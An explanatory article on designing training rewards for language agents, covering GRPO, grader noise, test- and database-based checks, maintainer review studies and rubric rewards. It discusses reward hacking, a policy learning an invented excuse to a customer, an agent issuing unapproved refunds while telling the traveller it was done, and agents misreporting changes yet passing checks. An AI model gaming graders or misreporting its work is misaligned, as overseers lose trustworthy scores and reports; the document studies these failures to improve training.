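# Reward specification for language agents on tasks where correctness is a matter of judgement

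## How rewards train a language agent, and what makes correctness a matter of judgement

Reward specification means deciding how to score a system's behaviour while it learns. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers train language agents this way. These agents are large language models that carry out a task over many steps by writing messages and calling software tools such as a code editor or an order database. A short program can compute the right score for some tasks, but no program can do so for tasks such as answering a complaint, writing a report or producing code that other people must maintain. For these, the developer has to choose another way to score attempts.

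### Policy, trajectory and reward

The model being trained is called the policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in a given situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text so far. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) bases its account of the field on treating the language model as a policy that makes a sequence of decisions.

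A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that receives a bug report and a code repository. At each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and issues a command, for instance to open a file, edit it or run a test, and the computer returns the output. The attempt ends when the agent submits its change or reaches a limit, which was 150 turns in the reinforcement learning stage. The trajectory includes the bug report, the commands and the outputs.

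The reward is the number assigned to an attempt. SWE-Master computes it by running two sets of tests on the changed code: tests that reproduce the bug, and tests that passed before the change and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A reward computed by running something, such as these tests, is called an execution-based reward. A reward can also combine scores on several criteria. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward arrives only at the end of the attempt and is a weighted sum, R = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …, where each Rᵢ is the score on one criterion and λᵢ is its weight. The main criterion is completing the task, and lesser ones include following a style guide or using particular tools.

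A grader is whatever assigns the score. Apart from programs, two kinds are common. A model grader is a language model that reads the attempt and scores it, sometimes against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, usually weighted and often specific to one task. A model grader that gives one overall score or preference without a rubric is a holistic grader. A reward model is a model trained to output a score, usually from records of which of two answers people preferred. The standard formula for this training is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that people prefer one answer to another at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible.

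Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true quality of the work. Even when the score comes from a test suite, the two can differ. Early in SWE-Master's reinforcement learning, about a fifth of trajectories earned zero because they ran out of budget before the agent submitted anything. When Song and colleagues evaluated the unsubmitted code, they found that 24.3% of those attempts had fixed the bug. They changed the system to submit whatever code exists when the budget runs out and give half the usual reward if it passes.

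Poor work can also receive a high score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends program checks wherever possible because they are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". When the two differ, a policy can raise its score without improving the work, or while making it worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some use a reference panel to detect it. The panel consists of stronger graders that check the training grader's scores and never take part in the training.

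### How scores become training signals

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is among the most common methods for turning scores into changes in the policy. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, the grader scores each one, and the method compares them. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (the attempt's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

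Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. When the score comes only at the end, everything the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage, so whether a sentence becomes more or less likely depends on how the whole attempt scored, not on how good the sentence was.

Two attempts are enough to show what the division does.

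| Rewards | Group mean | Distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.005 | 0.005 | +1 and −1 |

The gap in the first row is thirty times the gap in the second, but both rows give the same training signal. With two attempts, the size of the gap always cancels out, so the signal depends only on which attempt scored higher. (The figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives ±0.71 in both rows. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the divisor so that two identical scores give an advantage of zero.) Groups of two are used in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a finding that GRPO with two attempts per task matches or beats GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks, and attributes this to the method working mainly by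 contrasting better and worse attempts. The effect also occurs in larger groups. If seven attempts score 0.70 and an eighth scores 0.71, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38.

This matters because graders make errors. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true gap between two attempts is 0.3, the grader will put them in the wrong order about once in 90,000 comparisons. If the true gap is 0.01, it will do so 44 times in 100. GRPO gives the policy an equally strong signal in both cases. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that the gap GRPO uses is the true gap plus the grader's error, measured relative to the group's average error, so an inconsistent model grader can flip the sign of an advantage. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) observed this problem in image generation, where graders often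 give similar pictures nearly equal scores, and named it the "illusory advantage".

An experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests that the effect is large enough to matter for text. When a reward model graded responses to open-ended prompts, leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of another test, Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1, leaving it out made little difference. A language model judged the open-ended results, so they are also proxy scores, but the contrast between the two settings matches what the arithmetic predicts.

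*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that scaling each task separately speeds up learning under certain assumptions. It expects the benefit to last as long as the training tasks differ from one another. Song and colleagues left the division out, even though their rewards came from tests, because they thought it would bias training according to task difficulty. Developers can choose whether to use it, and the choice is riskiest when the grader is noisy and the attempts are close in quality, as is often the case in tasks that depend on judgement.

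### An illustration: the late order

Later sections return to the following invented example. A customer's order came five days late, and she writes to the shop to complain. The shop's rules permit either a refund or store credit. The agent can read the order and shipping records, write to the customer, and issue either remedy by changing the shop's database. The policy produces two attempts.

- Attempt A refunds the order at once. Its message acknowledges the delay but gives a cause that the agent has invented.
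- Attempt B acknowledges the delay, gives the true cause, offers both remedies and asks the customer which she wants. It leaves the database unchanged.

An obvious way to grade the attempts is to use the method from *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents. At the end of a conversation with a simulated customer, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any required information. If the correct final state for the late order is a completed refund, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes all of attempt A more likely, including the invented cause.

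*τ-bench* words each simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome can satisfy both the customer and the rules, and each retail task was run more than 40 times to find ambiguities. The paper also accepts that a reward of 1 might not be sufficient for success, since an agent could, for example, process a return without the confirmation that the rules require. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and advises test designers to reject any task whose grading is subjective, such as "make this game more fun". This is sound advice for building a reliable test, but it tends to keep tasks like the late order, in which the customer has not yet said what she wants, out of the tests that developers rely on most.

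### Costly checks and matters of judgement

Part of the late-order case is a question of fact, because the shipping records show why the parcel was late. Finding the answer may take time or a request to the courier, but two competent people with the same records would reach the same conclusion. Attempt A's invented cause is therefore an error, and detecting it takes work but doesn't require exercising taste or weighing values.

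Research on mathematics shows the same distinction. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks that are easy to verify, hard to verify and not verifiable at all. Its hard-to-verify problems have answers such as matrices or piecewise functions, which can be written correctly in many different forms. A common rule-based checker often failed to recognise that two forms were equivalent. In 168 cases where the checker disagreed with a language model, OpenAI's o3, the model was right 94% of the time according to human labels. The model grader was useful, but it was substituting for a calculation, and every problem had a right answer.

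A question is a matter of judgement when knowing all the facts does not settle it. This can happen for three reasons, and all three apply to the late order.

Quality may have several aspects. Attempt A settles the matter quickly and spares the customer a second message, while attempt B is truthful and leaves the choice to her. Suppose a grader weights prompt resolution at 0.6 and honesty at 0.4, and each attempt satisfies one of the two. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. If the weights are swapped, B scores higher. In both cases GRPO gives the higher-scoring attempt an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so a modest disagreement about weights reverses the training signal. Some people would reject the weighted sum and say that a false statement to a customer disqualifies an attempt, however fast the refund. A program can apply any of these rules, but it cannot show which is right. In their survey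 of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to single overall scores, which they say compress many qualities into one coarse signal and give little indication of what to improve.

Competent judges may also disagree, even when they assess the same aspect of quality with the same information. Two experienced service managers could differ on whether an immediate refund is considerate or presumptuous. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians grading answers for HealthBench, a test of medical advice, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Such differences need not be mistakes, but they can act as noise in training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads, where several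 people answer each request and seldom name the same titles. The usual method scored each list of recommendations against one person's reply. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, so little of it could reflect the quality of the list.

Finally, the right act may depend on the context. If the customer has already written that she wants her money back, attempt B's question wastes her time. If she shops there every week and the credit is worth more than the refund, attempt A has taken a better option from her. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this by defining a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Part of the shortfall from 1 is removable with further information. The rest is subjective, and no information could remove it, because the right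 output depends on matters with no fixed value. A task with no shortfall, such as arithmetic, is fully verifiable. A task whose shortfall is entirely removable is "ideally verifiable". For example, a program specification with a gap becomes checkable once somebody supplies the missing detail. A task with any subjective shortfall, such as creative writing, is unverifiable.

If this is right, a note on the customer's file could settle much of the late-order case, and some apparent disagreement may come from missing context. The HealthBench data partly support this. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would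 leave most of that variation in place.

Majumdar's scheme also requires deciding which outputs count as equivalent. For code, he treats all programs that pass the same tests as one answer. No comparable test exists for replies to a complaint, and deciding which replies are equally good is the judgement the grader was supposed to make.

### Four views on where the score should come from

Supporters of better executable checks would keep the program and improve it. For the late order, the program could compare the stated cause with the shipping records and accept a valid offer of both remedies.

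Others would write the judgement down as a rubric of weighted criteria, such as whether the message gives the true cause, offers the remedies that the rules allow and leaves the choice to the customer. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, presents this as a way to extend the successes of training with program-checked rewards to subjective tasks, since a model grader can check each criterion separately.

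Supporters of holistic graders would ask a capable model which of the two attempts is better. Aggarwal and colleagues treat rubric grading as a special case of this approach, arguing that a strong grader applies suitable criteria in its own reasoning without being given a list.

A fourth group holds that the standard should vary with the person and the context. On this view, attempt B deserves a high score if the customer has not said what she wants, and a lower one if she asked for a refund in her first message.

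## The case for executable checks, and where they fail

Once written, executable checks take little time or labour to apply. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the usual reasons: developers can reuse the tests on each new system, the tests run quickly, and nobody has to review the work by hand. This matters even more in training, where every attempt needs a score. One training run described below scheduled 144 attempts at each of 50 steps, or 7,200 in all.

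Checks are also mostly repeatable. The same program, run twice on the same code or records, should return the same score, so random grading error does not change the ranking of two attempts of similar quality. But some tests pass on one run and fail on the next on unchanged code, and *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this flakiness as a source of noise in the reward.

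A program that compares database records is also not affected by how confidently an agent describes its work. This matters because failed work often looks finished. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that runs support agents on simulated business records and then inspects the resulting records. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, about 85% ended with a closing message and no open question, and 81% had also changed at least one record. A grader that relied on such signs would have passed them. The comparison did not include a capable model grader reading the whole trajectory, so it is evidence against superficial grading rather than against model graders in general.

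### How tests and records become a score

A test-based reward can be as simple as one line of code. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a model is asked to write fib(n), a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A program runs the function and gives a reward of 1 if fib(10) equals 55. But a function that returns 55 for every input would also pass. Adding a second test, that fib(11) equals 89, would catch this error.

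Coding agents work on whole repositories, so their rewards usually combine tests of the bug fix with tests of existing behaviour, as in SWE-Master. Because every test must pass, an attempt that fixes the bug but fails one of 200 existing tests scores 0. Developers usually hide the tests from the agent, which makes it much harder for the agent to tailor its code to them.

ThinkingBox applies the same rule to databases. Each task starts with a known set of records, such as bookings, payments and support tickets. The agent reads and changes them through software tools while a language model plays the customer, who reveals some facts only when the agent asks. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records. At the end, a program computes a hash of the database, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and compares it with the hash of the expected final database. A missing change, a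 wrong value or an extra record alters the fingerprint. The reward is

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each c is 1 if the attempt passes that check and 0 if it does not.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. In the expected database, the booking includes the request "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", and the support ticket is marked as solved. The hotel cannot guarantee such a room, and no database field shows whether the agent told the guest so. A model grader therefore gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the final message says that the preference is subject to availability. The database result is multiplied by the grader's result, so an agent scores 0 if it announces the request with this caveat but leaves the field empty (0 × 1), or if it records the request but promises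 the room (1 × 0).

Microsoft advises against checking the order of the agent's tool calls. An agent might read the ticket before the booking, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error, and still complete the task. Checking the final records lets the agent choose how to get there.

The quiet-room task shows how a designer can make part of a vague request checkable. Code can't score "Look after this guest", but it can check the two records and the disclosure. A designer could do something similar with the late order by giving the simulated customer a preference for store credit, which she reveals only if asked, and letting the conversation continue. Attempt A, which refunds her at once, would then leave the database in the wrong state and score 0. Attempt B's question would bring out her preference, and the attempt would score 1 if the agent then issued the credit. The check would reward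 asking, although it has no criterion about asking, because the designer has decided what the customer wants, which the original case left open.

### Training on database checks

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes what happened when Microsoft used these checks as rewards. In its example, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company rules allow only after a manager approves. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. A grader that looked for a satisfied customer might well have passed these attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the model left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

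The training used GRPO, under which a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt receives the same score. Li and colleagues therefore ran the untrained model on a larger pool of tasks and kept those where its estimated success rate was between 8% and 90%. This left 187 tasks, none of them from the 507-task benchmark. They tested the model 20 times on each benchmark task, before and after training.

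| Result on the 507 benchmark tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The last row comes from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release. The rows suggest that training made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes but did not enable it to do new ones, which would still be valuable to a business. The trained model's average also passed GPT-6 Astra's, at 58.31%, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at 231 tasks, more than twice as many as the trained model.

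Two features of the experiment limit what it can prove. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft has not published the 187 training tasks, and that the notes accompanying the code describe the benchmark as new tasks from the same areas of work. The result therefore gives little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of work. The experiment also measured success with the same kind of check that had supplied the reward. For 477 of the 507 tasks, this check does not examine what the agent tells the customer, so it would miss an invented cause like Attempt A's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, misreport it and still pass. They accepted this because grading every message with a model would have made the scores less consistent.

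### False passes and false failures

A check can pass bad work (a false pass) or fail good work (a false failure). For the late order, a check for a refund makes both errors, because it passes attempt A, which contains an invented cause, and fails attempt B, which is truthful.

A faulty test's effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. If the test fails all eight attempts at a task, the policy has nothing to learn from. If one of the eight happens to pass, it receives an advantage of +2.65 and training makes the other seven less likely, however good they were.

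The best evidence on both errors comes from software, where developers have relied on tests the longest and experienced people can review the same work.

### Bad work that passes

METR's 2025 study compared tests with manual review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the original developer's tests. It passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its proposed code changes and found none ready to merge as written.

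Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, but one of them still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. Apart from core function, the patches that passed had much the same faults as those that failed. In this small sample, the tests gave little information about the other qualities that mattered to the projects.

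METR staff had made those judgements themselves, on the work of a single model. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the projects' own maintainers, who decide what enters the code, reviewed the patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real issues in open-source projects. Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, and their projects supplied 95 of the tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

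The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, all of which the projects had once merged. METR therefore used this figure as a baseline for how strict and inconsistent the review was, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. Before this adjustment, the share of tasks on which a model's patch passed the tests was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share on which the maintainers would merge it. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

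The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject sound AI-written patches as often as sound human-written ones, which cannot be verified from these data. METR also tried a more lenient standard that does not depend on the final decision, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written patches met this standard. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about minor flaws cannot explain most of the gap.

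METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not solve the reported problem, or its solution had bugs.
- **Damage to other code:** the patch solved the problem but broke something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or departed from the project's standards.

Another group had no recorded reason. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core faults among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

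Executable checks can detect only the reasons that affect how a patch behaves. A test can expose a core fault if it covers the situation in which the patch behaves wrongly, but no test of behaviour will reject a correct patch for being hard to read.

METR estimated the overstatement in terms of task length, measured by how long a person would take. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes according to the tests, but about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both figures required some extrapolation because most tasks in the benchmark have similar lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

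### Good work that fails

METR's study provides little evidence about false failures, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check that supported this assumption, maintainers looked at 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected valid work. However, METR had not chosen those patches at random, and the makers of SWE-bench Verified had already screened the benchmark for tests that would reject valid fixes.

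An audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with harder, longer and more realistic coding tasks, gave a much worse result. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automated filter, which compared each task's instructions with its tests and with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task in its code repository, ran tests and summarised what they found, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view before reading the automated analysis. They identified 249, or 34.1%.

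OpenAI placed the faults in four categories, which do not all produce the same kind of error.

| Category | What is wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of implementation that the instructions never mention | False failure |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer | False failure |
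| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | False failure |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |

"Low-coverage tests" was the human reviewers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The audit is therefore mostly evidence of false failures, with a substantial minority of false passes.

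If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, that model must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests would let some incomplete work through. On other tasks, the model may have guessed a requirement that the instructions omitted. Its score would then partly measure how well it anticipates the test writers' habits.

OpenAI says the tests are strict because open-source developers write them to confirm one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make them accept every other valid solution. When a benchmark reuses these tests as a general standard of correctness, an agent that solves the problem differently can fail. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had also found serious flaws, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

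### The defenders' reply

Supporters of executable checks can accept all of these findings and reply that the findings only concern badly made tests. OpenAI's remedy is new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers, and it notes that AI models now make it easier to find faults in existing benchmarks.

Work on database queries offers some support for this answer. A common way to grade a query is to run it and compare the rows it returns with those from a reference query. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, warn that such a match "is not semantic equivalence". For example, a query for all customers and a query for customers who ordered last year return the same rows if every customer in the test database ordered last year. The researchers had experts verify the training data and also changed the reward, though a program still computed it. Their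 model then exceeded the human score of 92.96% on a standard benchmark.

Another reply is to let the agent test and revise its work, as human developers do. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this on SWE-bench Verified in *ExecCritic*. An agent that writes both the patch and the test can make the same mistake in both. If it doesn't account for empty lists, its patch will mishandle them and its test will not include one. The researchers therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents. One wrote a test from the bug report and the unrepaired code, without seeing the other's work. The other repaired the code, received the test's output and could revise its patch up to five times, but could not change the test.

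The results depended on the quality of the tests. Without generated tests, the repair agent solved 61.2% of the tasks. When an untrained model of the same kind wrote the tests, success fell to 57.3%, and when the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, it rose to 65.3%. Tao and colleagues then trained the test writer with reinforcement learning. It received a positive reward only if its test failed on the original code and passed on the reference repair, and it received more if the test also separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of its tests that met both conditions for a positive reward rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. After they also trained the repair agent, the pair solved 72.6% of the tasks.

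Most of that gain came from better repair, since the trained repair agent solved 68.3% without any generated tests. The tests and revisions added 4.3 points but required extra computation. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to write useful checks, and that poor checks can be worse than none. It does not address METR's finding, because the final score came from the SWE-bench Verified tests, whose results the maintainers often rejected. The test writer's training also used those tests to label patches as correct or incorrect, so it could not learn about qualities that they leave out.

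METR's caveats give the defenders some further support. The agents had one attempt at each task and received no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review. METR does not claim that the models cannot produce mergeable code, and it thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tests and style checks. The study covered three projects and a single agent set-up, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written patches. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

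The models are also more than a year old. Newer ones may do better on the qualities that tests miss, but METR's figures cannot show whether they do. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR considered only models that were the best available at their release.

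Revision would probably close part of the gap, but an agent needs feedback to revise its work. A failing test can show that the code mishandles an empty list, while feedback that the code is too verbose has to come from a reviewer or a grader that stands in for one.

### What better tests can mend

Many of the errors above are easy to fix. More test cases would catch a function that always returns 55, and more thorough tests of the surrounding code would catch more of the damage that patches cause elsewhere. A linter, a program that checks code against formatting rules, would catch many of the style faults that METR found. If a test enforces an unstated requirement, the designer can state the requirement or remove the test. In each case, competent people who saw the error would agree that the check was wrong and largely agree on how to correct it.

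A designer can improve the check for the late order in the same way.

| Check | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| The database shows a completed refund | 1 | 0 |
| The database shows a completed refund, or the message offers both remedies | 1 | 1 |
| As in the second row, and the stated cause matches the shipping records | 0 | 1 |

The second check removes the false failure, but it gives both attempts the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal from the pair. The third check also removes the false pass. It needs a way to extract the stated cause from free text, such as a narrow question to a model grader like the one in the quiet-room task, but comparing that cause with the records is still a matter of fact.

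Now suppose the policy produces attempt C, which gives the true cause and both remedies in one curt line. C scores 1 under the third check, the same as B, although most customers would prefer B. To distinguish them, a program would need a measurable substitute for courtesy, such as a minimum length or the presence of an apology. An agent can satisfy either one without being courteous, and a brief, kind message might fail. Checking whether code is easy to read presents the same difficulty. A limit on function length would reject some clear code and accept some obscure code. A tighter limit produces more false failures and a looser one more false passes, so no setting removes both.

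Better tests also cannot settle disagreements between reviewers. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously merged, which limits how closely any check could match human decisions.

Designers often leave such cases out. When building the ThinkingBox benchmark, Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program could not verify. Each remaining task has a single correct final database, which rules out tasks with several defensible resolutions, such as the original late order. The rise from 51.7% to 60.78% is good evidence for executable checks where people can agree on the outcome in advance, but it doesn't show how to score the work that the designers excluded.

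Some developers use tests for what tests can measure and add written criteria for the rest. Four weeks after reporting its training results, Microsoft argued in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026) that reference answers capture only a limited range of what agents produce. It called for task-specific criteria and reusable rubrics refined by domain experts.

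## The case for writing the judgement down as a rubric

A service manager could probably say that a good reply about the late order should acknowledge that the parcel was late, give the true cause and offer a permitted remedy, even if the manager could not program a computer to recognise such a reply. Supporters of rubrics hold that experts in many fields can list requirements like these, and that a language model can then check an attempt against the list.

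Supporters of rubrics also value a written standard because people can inspect and correct it. If training begins to favour replies with invented causes, the manager can read the rubric, notice that no criterion covers the cause, and add one. A reward model trained on thousands of recorded preferences contains no sentence that she could read or change.

The argument is older than the current use of rubrics. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, observed that training on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of labels, and that publishing the labels explains little because nobody can summarise their combined effect. They replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. A language model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and they trained a reward model on its choices. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant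 to assistants trained on human harm labels. Bai and colleagues admitted they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should revise them.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* that one general principle could partly replace a long list, but concluded that specific principles were still useful. Later work became more specific, with a separate list for each task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes these lists as "nearly-verifiable criteria" for prompts without a clearly verifiable answer.

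### From a prompt to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Turning this prompt into a reward takes four steps.

1. The developer obtains a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. Here the answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky.
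2. A language model reads the prompt and the reference answer and writes a rubric. This one has seven criteria, each with a weight and an importance label. An essential criterion is that the response recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A less important one is that it explains why the first dose is only partial.
3. The policy writes several responses. A model grader checks each response against each criterion and gives a verdict of 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if it does not.
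4. A program combines the verdicts into a single reward.

The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is the verdict on one criterion and each w is its weight. With positive weights, the division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are on the same scale whether a prompt has seven criteria or twenty. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a test-based reward is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion that a program checks.

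A rubric can also mix the two kinds of check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for some criteria the model grader only copies the relevant value out of the response, and a scoring tool checks whether it is right. The grader scores the other criteria itself as 0, 0.5 or 1, so a partly correct answer can get half credit.

Instead of using a weighted sum, a developer can show the grader the response and the whole rubric and ask for one score from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. The developer doesn't have to choose numerical weights, because the grader determines how much each failure matters, but the developer also can't see how much weight the grader gave each one.

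Separate verdicts on each criterion contain more information than one overall judgement. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a developer can work out from the verdicts which of two responses the rubric favours, but cannot recover the verdicts from the preference. Separate verdicts also allow partial credit, an advantage that Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues emphasise in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a response has an independent 80% chance of satisfying each. It will satisfy all 20 about 1.2% of the time. In about 91% of groups of eight responses, none will satisfy all 20, and an all-or-nothing reward would give the policy nothing to learn from. A weighted sum of the verdicts still separates a response that meets 17 criteria from one that meets 14.

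### Scoring the late order

Suppose the manager gives her three criteria weights of 5, 3 and 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues or offers a remedy that the rules permit | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the true cause of the delay | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the delay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

The rubric reverses the order that the database check gave, so training now makes the invented cause less likely.

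The reversal depends on the words "or offers" in the first criterion. Without them, B would fail that criterion and score 0.5, and A would be ahead again. By including them, the manager has decided that leaving the choice to the customer is an acceptable way to handle the complaint. Another manager might disagree, but both can read the criterion and argue about it.

A rubric can also cover qualities that a program cannot measure well. Attempt C gave the true cause and both remedies in one curt line. If the manager adds a fourth criterion, "The message is courteous", with a weight of 2, B still scores 1.0. C scores 10/12, or 0.83, if it satisfies the original three. But "courteous" leaves most of the judgement to the grader, and a different grader might pass C on this criterion.

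### What Rubrics as Rewards found

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether such scores make a good training reward. They assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The policy, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy.

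The researchers trained the same policy with several other rewards for comparison. In one, the grader received only the prompt and the response and gave a score from 1 to 10. In another, it also received the reference answer. A third used the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response was correct and concise.

Implicit aggregation worked best of the rubric methods. On HealthBench, the policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the policy trained on plain scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored 7% higher. Prompt-specific rubrics did better than the generic criteria, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the generic criteria missing what each prompt required.

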